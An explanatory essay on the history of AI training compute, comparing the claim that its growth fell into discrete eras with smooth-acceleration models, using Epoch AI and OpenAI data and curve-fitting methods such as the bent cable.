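# Discrete Eras or Continuous Acceleration in the Growth of AI Training Compute

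## Training compute since 1950 and two ways to describe its growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in an AI model's final training run, which sets the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to their final values. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Since the early 1950s, the training compute of AI systems has grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). It grew slowly until about 2010 and has grown much faster since.

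The growth rate of training compute has changed since 1950, but it is less clear how. In one view, the history consists of a few eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth, separated by fairly definite dates. In the other, the growth rate has risen continuously, and the eras are divisions that people have imposed on a continuous trend.

The definition excludes compute that a developer uses before the final run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public data on the subject, thinks it likely that OpenAI used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Training compute records therefore cover only single runs, and the total compute a company uses for development can grow at a different rate.

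### How to count the operations

Developers rarely publish a model's training compute, so others usually have to estimate it. One method counts the operations from the model's design. Each connection in a neural network requires a multiplication and an addition, so passing one example forward through the network takes about two FLOP per connection. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, so each example takes about three times the compute of a forward pass. Training compute is that amount multiplied by the number of examples and the number of times the run goes through them (the epochs). For the transformer, the design behind current language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page simplifies the calculation to 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs.

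The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, and Epoch puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Developers often don't report utilisation, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

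OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from the University of Toronto, in an analysis first published in 2018. AlexNet's training run went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and one forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds. The total is 1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3, which OpenAI puts at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (the rounded inputs give slightly more). This equals 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, OpenAI's preferred unit. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

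For the hardware method, AlexNet's creators had reported five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Two chips × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × a utilisation of one third gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two answers differ by about 7 per cent, far less than the factor of two or three that OpenAI allows for its estimates after 2012. (For older systems it aims only for the right order of magnitude.)

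The methods also give similar estimates for much larger models. For Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI's *Records* page gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP based on the parameters and data and 7.7 × 10²³ based on the chip-hours.

Even when the arithmetic is right, estimates of training compute can differ enormously depending on what they count. OpenAI reported that compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in 2017. Epoch AI, in its list of notable models since 2010, estimates AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's. Over five years, OpenAI's ratio implies growth of roughly twelvefold a year and Epoch's roughly fourfold. A likely reason for the gap is that AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, and its total depends heavily on whether the compute used to generate those games is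 included. Anyone who fits a curve through the 2010s has to include or exclude that compute, whether or not they realize it.

### The logarithmic scale

Nearly all of this history would be invisible on an ordinary chart. If the bar for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 were a metre high, the bar for GPT-3, from 2020, would be 0.6 millimetres high and AlexNet's about a nanometre. Researchers therefore plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same height. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in OOMs a year.

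A slope of *s* orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year means that training compute grows by a factor of 10 to the power *s* each year and doubles every 0.301/*s* years, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.301.

| OOMs a year | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| 0.30 | 2× | 1 year |
| 0.67 | 4.7× | 5.4 months |
| 0.70 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| 1.06 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |

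OpenAI estimated a doubling time of two years for 1959 to 2012 and 3.4 months for the years just after. The rates of 4.7× and 5× are more recent figures from Epoch.

### What Epoch's dataset contains

At its latest count, Epoch's database held 3,731 models, including 1,429 with a training compute figure and 1,128 marked as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or comparable historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost exceeds a million dollars or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. Epoch's staff can add others at their discretion.

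Epoch's pages use slightly different criteria. The database's question-and-answer page sets a citation threshold of 1,000 and defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. The *Records* page counts only the five largest, which yields 138 models. Below, "frontier" means the ten largest, except where a source's figure uses five.

The cost criterion allows a 2025 model to count as notable for its size alone, whereas a 1960s system had to be influential. This adds large recent runs to the sample with no counterpart among early systems, so the criterion may account for some of the shape of a curve through all notable models.

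The database also has few early models. In June 2026 it held 215 from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. The 215 average fewer than four a year over six decades, and some have no compute estimate. They came mostly from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search.

The compute estimates are also uncertain. Epoch has 90 per cent confidence that its "confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because Epoch had only secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. A factor of 31 amounts to about two years of growth at the present pace of 0.7 OOMs a year, but about ten years at 0.15 OOMs a year. The same error therefore makes the date of an early change in growth much less certain than the date of a recent one. Independent errors largely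 cancel across hundreds of models but may not across a few dozen, and errors in the same direction don't cancel however many models there are.

Epoch also does not adjust for the precision of the arithmetic and counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Chips can perform 16-bit operations faster, so some of the recorded growth presumably comes from a move to lower-precision arithmetic.

### Landmarks, and the trend in late 2026

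The record starts with Theseus, a mechanical mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built to learn its way through a maze. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* dates it to July 1950. Theseus ran on telephone relays and performed no floating-point arithmetic, so any compute figure for it has to count some other kind of operation. Compute figures are more meaningful from 2010 onwards.

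| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (Johns Hopkins, language) | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| AlexNet (Toronto, vision) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, language and vision) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, multimodal) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ |

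The first five values come from Epoch's list, where the Johns Hopkins model is the largest entry for 2010. Grok 4, fifteen years later, used ten orders of magnitude more compute. The last value comes from the *New York Times*, as reported in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). It makes GPT-6 Astra the largest known training run, though an undated Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest.

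A trend can't be read directly from such a table because it depends on which models are included. Compute grew by 0.65 OOMs a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 0.59 from GPT-4 to Grok 4, which looks like a mild slowdown. If Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) replaces GPT-4, the rate is 0.63 in both intervals.

On its *Trends in AI* page, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch's summary gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Over that time, the trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch's headline rate is 4.4× a year, while its regression table lists 4.7×, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The difference between 4.7× and 5× is not evidence of acceleration, because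 the two figures cover different sets of models as well as different years.

The choice of models matters because their training compute varies so widely. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute for Epoch's 428 notable models explains only 60 per cent of the variation. In the summer of 2025, the list gained both Grok 4 and a Google DeepMind weather model trained with about 50,000 times less compute.

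The most recent growth is the hardest to measure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that half of the models have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. GPT-6 Astra used about twice the compute of Grok 4. Even if it came out on the first day of 2026, compute grew by less than 0.7 OOMs a year between the two models, but a larger undisclosed run would change this estimate.

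The most capable models may no longer be the ones trained with the most compute. According to the discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total. This also complicates one of Epoch's fallback methods, which is to estimate undisclosed training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch tries to compare only models of similar efficiency, but its estimate will be too high if a developer has found a way to get the same scores with less compute.

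### What the two descriptions claim

Acceleration here means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, for example from fivefold a year to sixfold and then sevenfold. In everyday speech, steady exponential growth is also acceleration, because it adds more each year. Compute that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows fivefold a year gains 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year and 2 × 10²⁵ in the second. On a logarithmic plot, steady fivefold growth is a straight line, while accelerating growth curves upward.

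Smooth acceleration is the view that the slope of the logarithmic plot has risen continuously. On this view, the slope may have risen faster in some decades than in others, but there was no date at which one growth rate stopped and another began.

On the view that training compute grew in discrete eras, as in OpenAI's division of the record at 2012, the growth rate was constant within each era and changed abruptly between eras. People tend to accept or reject these two claims together, but either can be true without the other.

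Suppose training compute grew by 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2005, the growth rate then rose gradually for ten years, and it has stayed at 0.7 OOMs a year since 2015. The rate was constant for long periods before and after the transition, but no single year separates them, so any break date a researcher estimates will depend on the sample. Now suppose instead that the rate jumped within months in 2010 and has changed gradually ever since. This history has a real break, but the rate measured just after it would be a poor estimate of today's rate.

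Calling a change "abrupt" also requires a timescale. Training compute varies by several orders of magnitude among notable models from the same year, so a change spread over two or three years may be indistinguishable from an instantaneous one. A useful analysis would therefore estimate how long a transition must last before the data can rule it out.

Even if both claims are false, smooth acceleration would need separate evidence. Both would also be false if the growth rate had risen gradually through the 2010s and fallen slightly since, and in that case compute growth would not be accelerating now.

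## The eras that have been proposed and how their boundaries were drawn

### OpenAI's four eras, and then two

The main chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) has fifteen systems on it, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, at the end of 2017. OpenAI picked well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and drew one straight line through them with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Alongside this single trend, the company described "four distinct eras", which differ in the hardware that researchers had and in how many chips they could use at once. (GPUs are graphics chips, which suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for that arithmetic.)

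| Period | Hardware and parallelism | Compute of typical results (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning | None on the chart |
| 2012 to 2014 | Most results used one to eight GPUs | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | Large results used 10 to 100 faster GPUs; spreading the data over more chips brought diminishing returns | 0.1 to 10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | New training methods, TPUs and faster connections between chips raised the limits | No range given |

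The middle of the range rises from 0.01 petaflop/s-days in the 2012–2014 period to 1 petaflop/s-day in the 2014–2016 period. This hundredfold rise in two years, or tenfold a year, roughly matches the slope of OpenAI's line. So the periods describe how researchers kept up a steady trend, and the growth rate needn't have changed between them. If an era is a period with its own constant growth rate, everything on the 2018 chart belongs to a single era.

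In 2019 OpenAI added about ten older systems to its chart, the earliest being the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. It wrote that "we clearly see two distinct eras", divided at 2012, with compute doubling every two years in the first and every 3.4 months in the second. The slower rate roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI also wrote that booms and busts in AI investment had little visible effect on the compute trend. However, its data cover only systems that learn, so they exclude expert systems, which attracted substantial investment before 2012.

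These two eras differ in growth rate, but OpenAI didn't describe any search for the best date to divide them. Its original chart also began in 2012, so the boundary separates two samples of systems. OpenAI chose the newer systems partly because they used a lot of compute. If it applied this criterion less strictly to the older ones, the chart would show a jump in level at 2012 regardless of the underlying trend.

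### The three eras of 2022

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have published experimental results, advance the state of the art, and meet a standard of importance similar to Epoch's criteria for notable models. Systems from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the authors used their own judgement of importance.

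They then removed five systems that used unusually little compute for their time, often from new areas such as poker or hide-and-seek, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute in each period. They estimated the uncertainty in the slopes with a bootstrap, refitting each line to 1,000 random resamples of the data. In each resample, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. That range is narrow for the oldest systems, whose compute OpenAI had tried to estimate only to the right order of magnitude.

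| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time (95 per cent interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* proposed the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. The large-scale models came from unusually big training runs, mostly by large companies, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go-playing system, in late 2015.

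Sevilla and colleagues proposed that a second trend line appeared above the first in late 2015, beginning the Large-Scale Era. Regular-scale models continued on their old path, with training compute doubling every 5.9 months after 2016, compared with 5.3 months for all models from 2010 to 2016. The Large-Scale Era therefore didn't replace the previous era, although the names suggest it did. The change around 2010 was different because a single line became steeper.

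The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much more compute the large-scale models used than the others. The abstract says 10 to 100 times as much, while the conclusion has them starting 100 to 1,000 times higher. The fitted lines differ by a factor of about 1,300 at the beginning of 2016 and 30 in early 2022. At that pace they would meet in about 2027. A large-scale model is by definition one that uses far more compute than its contemporaries, so the lines couldn't cross, and at least one of the two growth rates had to change within a few years. The authors thought the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise.

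### Why 2010

AlexNet is the usual starting point for deep learning, because it beat older methods by a wide margin in an image-recognition contest in September 2012. Sevilla and colleagues started their Deep Learning Era two years earlier, for historical reasons. They argued that other systems had already had the features that people associate with AlexNet:

- Researchers had built networks at least as large since the early 2000s, and by 2010 Cireşan and colleagues had trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
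- Steinkraus and colleagues had explained the value of GPUs for machine learning in 2005, and others were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006.
- In 2010 Mikolov and colleagues beat all competitors on a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and Cireşan and colleagues made large gains in recognizing handwritten digits.

Speech recognition points to a similar date. The organizers of a 2009 workshop suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its difficulties, and by 2012 four leading research groups had jointly published their view that such networks would bring major advances. The authors concluded that machine learning switched to deep learning between 2009 and 2012, and that 2010 fitted the evidence best.

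This evidence shows when researchers took up deep networks and GPUs, but compute could have started growing faster somewhat before or after that. The compute data don't identify a particular year either. The authors saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition, which is also consistent with a gradual change, and wrote that it "is not clear when the Deep Learning Era starts".

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" tests whether the choice between 2010 and 2012 as the boundary matters. Compute doubled every 5.6 months in the fit that starts in 2010, which has 77 models, and every 5.7 months in the fit that starts in 2012, which has 72. The headline figure of 5.7 months is labeled "2010 to 2022", but it and its 72 models match the fit from 2012. The doubling time for the earlier period falls from 21.3 to 19.6 months if that period runs through 2011.

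The growth rates are therefore safe to quote with either date. But the check couldn't have shown much about the date itself, because starting in 2012 removes only 7 of the 98 models in the later period. Finding the year that fits best would require placing the break at many dates and comparing the total error for each, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

Heim (2023), a summary of the paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* published under the same title, gives the start of the Deep Learning Era as 2012 in one paragraph and as between 2010 and 2012 in another.

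### Which models are large-scale

The late-2015 boundary depends on which models count as large-scale. Sevilla and colleagues report that they first picked out the models that seemed to form a separate group on the plot, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. Under that rule, a model from 2016 or later is large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for other models published around the same time.

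The threshold for the large-scale group, 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, is low. In a normal distribution, about 22 per cent of cases lie above it. The rule puts 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022, or 24 per cent, in the large-scale group. A single population with a wide spread would produce an upper group of about this size, so the rule can't show that the large-scale models are a separate kind.

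When the authors announced the paper online, a commenter raised much the same worry. To the commenter, the large-scale category seemed to be just the few models that used the most compute each year, marked in a different colour. The commenter asked why it left out the large language models Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformer, and suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to very different conclusions.

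Sevilla replied that it was reasonable to be suspicious, and described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience". He named thirteen models that could reasonably go on either side of the line, which is a lot for a group of about twenty. But he stood by the distinction because he thought companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship models around 2016. He also said the authors should have been more open about the effect of choosing another threshold, and they later added a test to the paper.

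| Threshold (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Regular-scale models | Their doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 63 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 57 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 51 | 6.7 months |

The doubling times barely change, even though the lowest threshold adds twelve models to the original twenty. This answers part of the objection, since the growth rates don't depend on exactly where the threshold is set. But each version of the test starts by dividing the models into two groups, so it can't establish whether the models actually form two groups.

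The best evidence for a real jump is the paper's separate analysis of models that set a new record for training compute, which needs no threshold. The fitted line for the records up to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the line for the following years starts at 10²¹ or higher. But each of the later fits includes only seven to nine models, and the authors warned that a few extreme cases can dominate a trend in records.

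Two of these extreme cases are later versions of AlphaGo. As another commenter noted, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, had 22 times the training compute of any earlier system in the dataset. AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year and held the record until August 2021. Without these two systems, compute among record-setting models grew about as fast after 2015 as before. The slower growth of the large-scale models may therefore be due in large part to two systems near the start of the series.

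### One trend or two between 2012 and 2017

The large-scale group also matters for the apparent conflict between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. When Sevilla and colleagues analyzed only the models from OpenAI's period in their own larger dataset, they got 3.7 months, which is close to OpenAI's result. The two analyses therefore mostly agree about those years, and the remaining question is what happened afterwards.

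One possible explanation is that compute followed a single trend, growing very fast until the end of 2017 and then more slowly. Another is that there were two trends from late 2015, and OpenAI had combined them. If very large models start to appear near the end of a series, a single line fitted to all the models will be steeper, even if compute is growing no faster among the very large models or among the rest.

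| Models | Doubling time to December 2017 | Doubling time from December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months |

A single trend fitted to all models gives a doubling time of 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and 4.5 months after it. If large-scale models follow a separate trend, only they slowed, while regular-scale models hardly changed pace. The samples are too small to choose between these two readings from the doubling times alone. There may even have been no slowdown, because the 95 per cent intervals for all models overlap widely, running from 2.8 to 6.2 months in the earlier period and from 3.3 to 7.1 months in the later one.

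Compute doubles every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 months in the second, yet a single line through the whole decade gives 5.7 months, slower than either. This is possible because the two lines don't meet. The line for all models reaches about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, and the next one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. The one-trend reading therefore requires a sudden drop in compute as well as a change of pace, and it's hard to see why compute would have dropped. Removing the large-scale models favours the two-trend reading because it shrinks the drop, but a roughly fivefold drop remains.

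Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends for other reasons, one of which was that this reading better predicted what happened after 2017. They cited Alex Lyzhov, who had found in 2021 that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, from two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in that time. This rules out a single trend that continued at OpenAI's rate, but not one that slowed down after 2017, which is the version Sevilla and colleagues were comparing with their own.

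Their other reason was that they thought a sharp break in funding explained the large-scale models. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These costs fall from each system to the next, so they fit a few exceptional projects at least as well as a lasting new level of spending. The authors granted that, without inside knowledge, they couldn't tell whether such projects were a different category or the continuation of a trend.

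The large-scale group also depends on the uncertain estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Lyzhov's ratio implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times the figure in Epoch's present list. With the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero would lie about midway between the 2022 trend lines for regular-scale and large-scale models, and would no longer clearly belong to either group.

### How later work used the eras

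Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) presents the third era cautiously. It describes the three-way division as "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper and says that the apparent large-scale trend could be noise. *Projecting compute trends*, Epoch AI's follow-up forecast from the same dataset, uses only two historical growth rates, one for the years before 2010 and one for the years since.

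By 2024 Epoch AI had also given up the 0.76 threshold, which it said it had chosen to match its intuition about which models were at the frontier. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* replaces the threshold with the top-ten definition. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew by 3.7× a year among models that met the old definition and by 5.3× among those that met the new one. Both rates come from the same database and cover the same years, so the difference is entirely due to the definition of a frontier model.

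Other papers have adapted the scheme in different ways. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, charts two eras divided around 2010 and doesn't mention a Large-Scale Era. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) keeps all three eras but presents them as consecutive periods: 1950 to 2010, 2010 to 2016 and 2016 to 2022. The original claim was that the existing trend continued for most models after 2016 while a few much larger models appeared alongside them, but a reader of this version could easily conclude that the growth rate of AI training compute changed that year.

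Researchers have divided much the same period into two, three or four eras, taking the boundaries from the history of the technology or from what they saw on a plot. Lohn in 2023 and Epoch AI in 2024 later made formal comparisons between different curves.

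## The curves being compared

To compare eras with smooth acceleration, researchers turn each description into a formula and fit it to the data. In the formulas below, *t* is the date in years, *C* is training compute and *y* is the base-10 logarithm of *C*. The slope of *y* over time is the growth rate in OOMs a year. The other letters are parameters that set the shape of each curve, not parameters of an AI model.

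| Curve | Formula for *y* | Parameters | Growth rate (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | a + bt | 2 | b |
| Kinked exponential | a + bt, plus d(t − τ) after date τ | 4 | b, then b + d |
| Discontinuous exponential | a + bt, plus j + d(t − τ) after date τ | 5 | b, then b + d |
| Log-quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 | b + 2ct |
| Double exponential | a + exp(m + rt) | 3 | r × exp(m + rt) |
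| Hyperbola, C = A/(T − t)ᵏ | log A − k log(T − t) | 3 | 0.434k/(T − t) |

Extra parameters let a curve follow the data more closely, noise included, so the usual scoring rules charge for each one.

### Straight lines with and without a break

A simple exponential has the same doubling time in 1955 as in 2025. Any lasting change in the growth rate counts against it.

A kinked exponential has two straight lines that meet at the break, τ. Growth speeds up there if *d* is positive and slows down if *d* is negative. Nothing in the formula explains why the break should come in a particular year, or why there should be only one. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted this curve and three others to six measures of progress in computing, data storage and data transmission. They expected the kinked curve to predict poorly, because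 a researcher who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third.

In its 2024 tables, Epoch AI calls this curve "discrete acceleration" even when growth slows after the break, which can mislead. The label is accurate for notable models, whose training compute grows 5.55× a year after the break, compared with 4.14× for a single line through the whole period. For frontier models, compute grows 3.33× a year after the break, compared with 5.26× for the single line, a change that Epoch describes as a slowdown in the text.

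A discontinuous exponential adds a jump, *j*, so the two lines needn't meet. Anyone who fits a separate line to each era is using this curve, even if they don't mean to claim that compute jumped. In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, the line for the years before 2010 ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the line for all models since then starts at 10¹⁵, five times as high. Moving the boundary to 2012 makes the jump about thirtyfold.

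Published parameter counts don't always match the table. Nagy and colleagues count four parameters for the simple exponential and six for the kinked one, but each count includes two that describe the noise, so the difference is still two. Epoch's scores and significance tests for its 333 notable models are consistent only if it counted three more parameters for the kinked curve than for the simple one, and four more for the discontinuous curve. A plain count gives two and three more, so Epoch's scores penalize breaks more than the formulas require.

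### Curves that accelerate smoothly

In a log-quadratic curve, the growth rate changes by the same amount every year, so it can rise throughout or fall throughout, but it can't hold steady for decades and then rise. If it rises, it must have been negative at some point in the past, which can be a problem for a record that goes back to the 1950s.

In a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially, doubling every 0.693/*r* years. If *r* is positive, the growth rate is never negative and never falls. Compute grows very large but remains finite at every date.

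A hyperbola reaches infinity at the date *T*. Its proportional growth rate is k/(T − t), and multiplying by 0.434, the base-10 logarithm of *e*, converts this to OOMs a year. The rate doubles each time the remaining time halves, while the doubling time of compute falls linearly to zero at *T*. Growth on a hyperbola therefore can't slow down, and the curve must eventually fail to describe training compute, which can't be infinite.

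World population is an example of such a failure. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, revisits a hyperbola from 1960 that reached infinite population in 2026. A hyperbola fitted to newer data still matches population well from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. But after 2000 population growth fell below the curve, and Yakovenko now expects population to peak. The same data also show that growth can accelerate smoothly and still contain a break. Around 1693, population moved from one accelerating curve to a steeper one, and the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled.

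The three smooth curves can be similar over the past few decades but differ in almost every other respect. The curves below illustrate this and are not fits to the data. Each has a growth rate of 0.2 OOMs a year in 1981 and 0.65 in 2016, which are roughly the rates that Sevilla and colleagues found for 1952 to 2010 and 2010 to 2022, placed at the middle of each period.

| Curve | Rate in 1952 | 1981 | 2016 | 2026 |
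|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Log-quadratic | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Double exponential | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Hyperbola | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.82 |

In the log-quadratic, training compute shrinks until 1965, while the hyperbola reaches infinity in 2031. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. They could reject the simple exponential for all six of their measures, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. But they couldn't choose between the other curves, which were close together over the years with data and diverged widely afterwards.

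A hyperbola can also look almost exactly like an exponential. If *T* is a thousand years away and *k* is large, the growth rate rises by only about 7 per cent in seventy years. A hyperbola with free parameters should therefore fit any dataset at least about as well as an exponential does. But in Epoch AI's comparison for frontier models, the hyperbola fits much worse. Epoch must have used a more restricted formula, or its fitting procedure must have stopped before it reached the best curve. The size of the difference in fit is therefore not evidence about whether frontier growth has accelerated, though it may well not have.

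### A bend of adjustable width

The kinked exponential and the log-quadratic are both special cases of the bent cable, a curve made of two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications* (Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge, 2006) developed the statistical theory for fitting it, because researchers who fit a kink are often tempted to conclude that a change was abrupt when they have only assumed it.

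The bent cable has five parameters: the four of the kinked exponential and a transition width, *w*. (Chiu and colleagues use half the width, so their figures need doubling.) The bend starts at τ − w/2 and ends at τ + w/2. Its formula has three parts:

- Before the bend, y = a + bt, and the growth rate is b.
- During the bend, y = a + bt + d(t − τ + w/2)²/(2w), and the rate rises or falls in a straight line from b to b + d.
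- After the bend, y = a + bt + d(t − τ), and the rate is b + d.

A bent cable is a kinked exponential when the width of its bend, *w*, is 0, and a log-quadratic when the bend covers the whole record. A bend several decades wide amounts to smooth acceleration for most of the history of AI training. A researcher can then ask which values of *w* fit the data instead of whether growth changed abruptly or smoothly. The curve doesn't cover every possibility, since the growth rate still has to be constant outside the bend, and no value of *w* makes it a hyperbola.

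A wide bend can appear even if every research group changed course abruptly. Ferreira and Zocchi (2020), in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*, show that a bent cable results from averaging many sharp kinks whose dates are spread evenly over the width of the bend. Suppose every group switched overnight from 0.2 to 0.65 OOMs a year, with the switch dates spread evenly from 2005 to 2015. The average of their logarithms would follow a ten-year bend exactly, so the field as a whole would have accelerated smoothly even though each group had two distinct eras.

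Another, older formula for rounding off a kink uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, and forces the curve through the corner where the two straight lines meet. Ferreira and Zocchi note that this produces an unnatural bulge on either side of the corner. With rates of 0.2 and 0.65, the growth rate would first dip to about 0.16, then climb to about 0.69 and settle back to 0.65, whereas in a bent cable it would only rise. Someone who fitted the hyperbolic tangent curve to training compute could therefore report a recent slowdown that came entirely from the formula.

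### A kink or a bend in 2010

Suppose growth rose from 0.2 to 0.65 OOMs a year around 2010, either at a sharp kink or over a bend centred on that year. The two curves are identical outside the bend and furthest apart at its centre. Setting t = τ in the formula gives a gap there of d × w/8, where *d* is the change in growth rate, here 0.45 OOMs a year.

With a ten-year bend, for example, growth starts to speed up in 2005 and reaches 0.425 OOMs a year by 2010. It averages 0.3125 OOMs a year over those five years, so compute rises by 1.56 OOMs. On the kinked curve, compute rises by 5 × 0.2 = 1 OOM, so the gap in 2010 is 0.56 OOMs.

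| Width of bend | Years covered | Largest gap (OOMs) | Gap as a factor | Models from 2010 needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2008 to 2012 | 0.23 | 1.7× | 79 |
| 10 years | 2005 to 2015 | 0.56 | 3.7× | 13 |
| 30 years | 1995 to 2025 | 1.69 | 49× | 2 |

Individual models typically lie about one OOM from the trend. When Epoch AI tested its curves on models left out of the fit, the typical error was 0.7 to 0.9 OOMs for frontier models and 1.8 for notable models, assuming it used base-10 logarithms. A four-year bend is much smaller than this scatter and a ten-year bend is about half its size, so only the thirty-year bend clearly stands out.

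Averaging over many models reduces the noise. The last column of the table gives the number of models needed to make the gap twice the standard error of their average, if the scatter is one OOM. These numbers are too low for real data, because they apply only if all the models date from 2010 and the two straight lines are already known. In practice, models are spread over the whole bend, where the average gap is only a third of the largest one, and fitting the kink's date and slopes to the data can reduce the gap further. A sample like that of Sevilla and colleagues, with seven models from 2010 and 2011 combined, has little chance of distinguishing a sharp kink from a four-year bend, and even a ten-year bend would probably be hard to detect.

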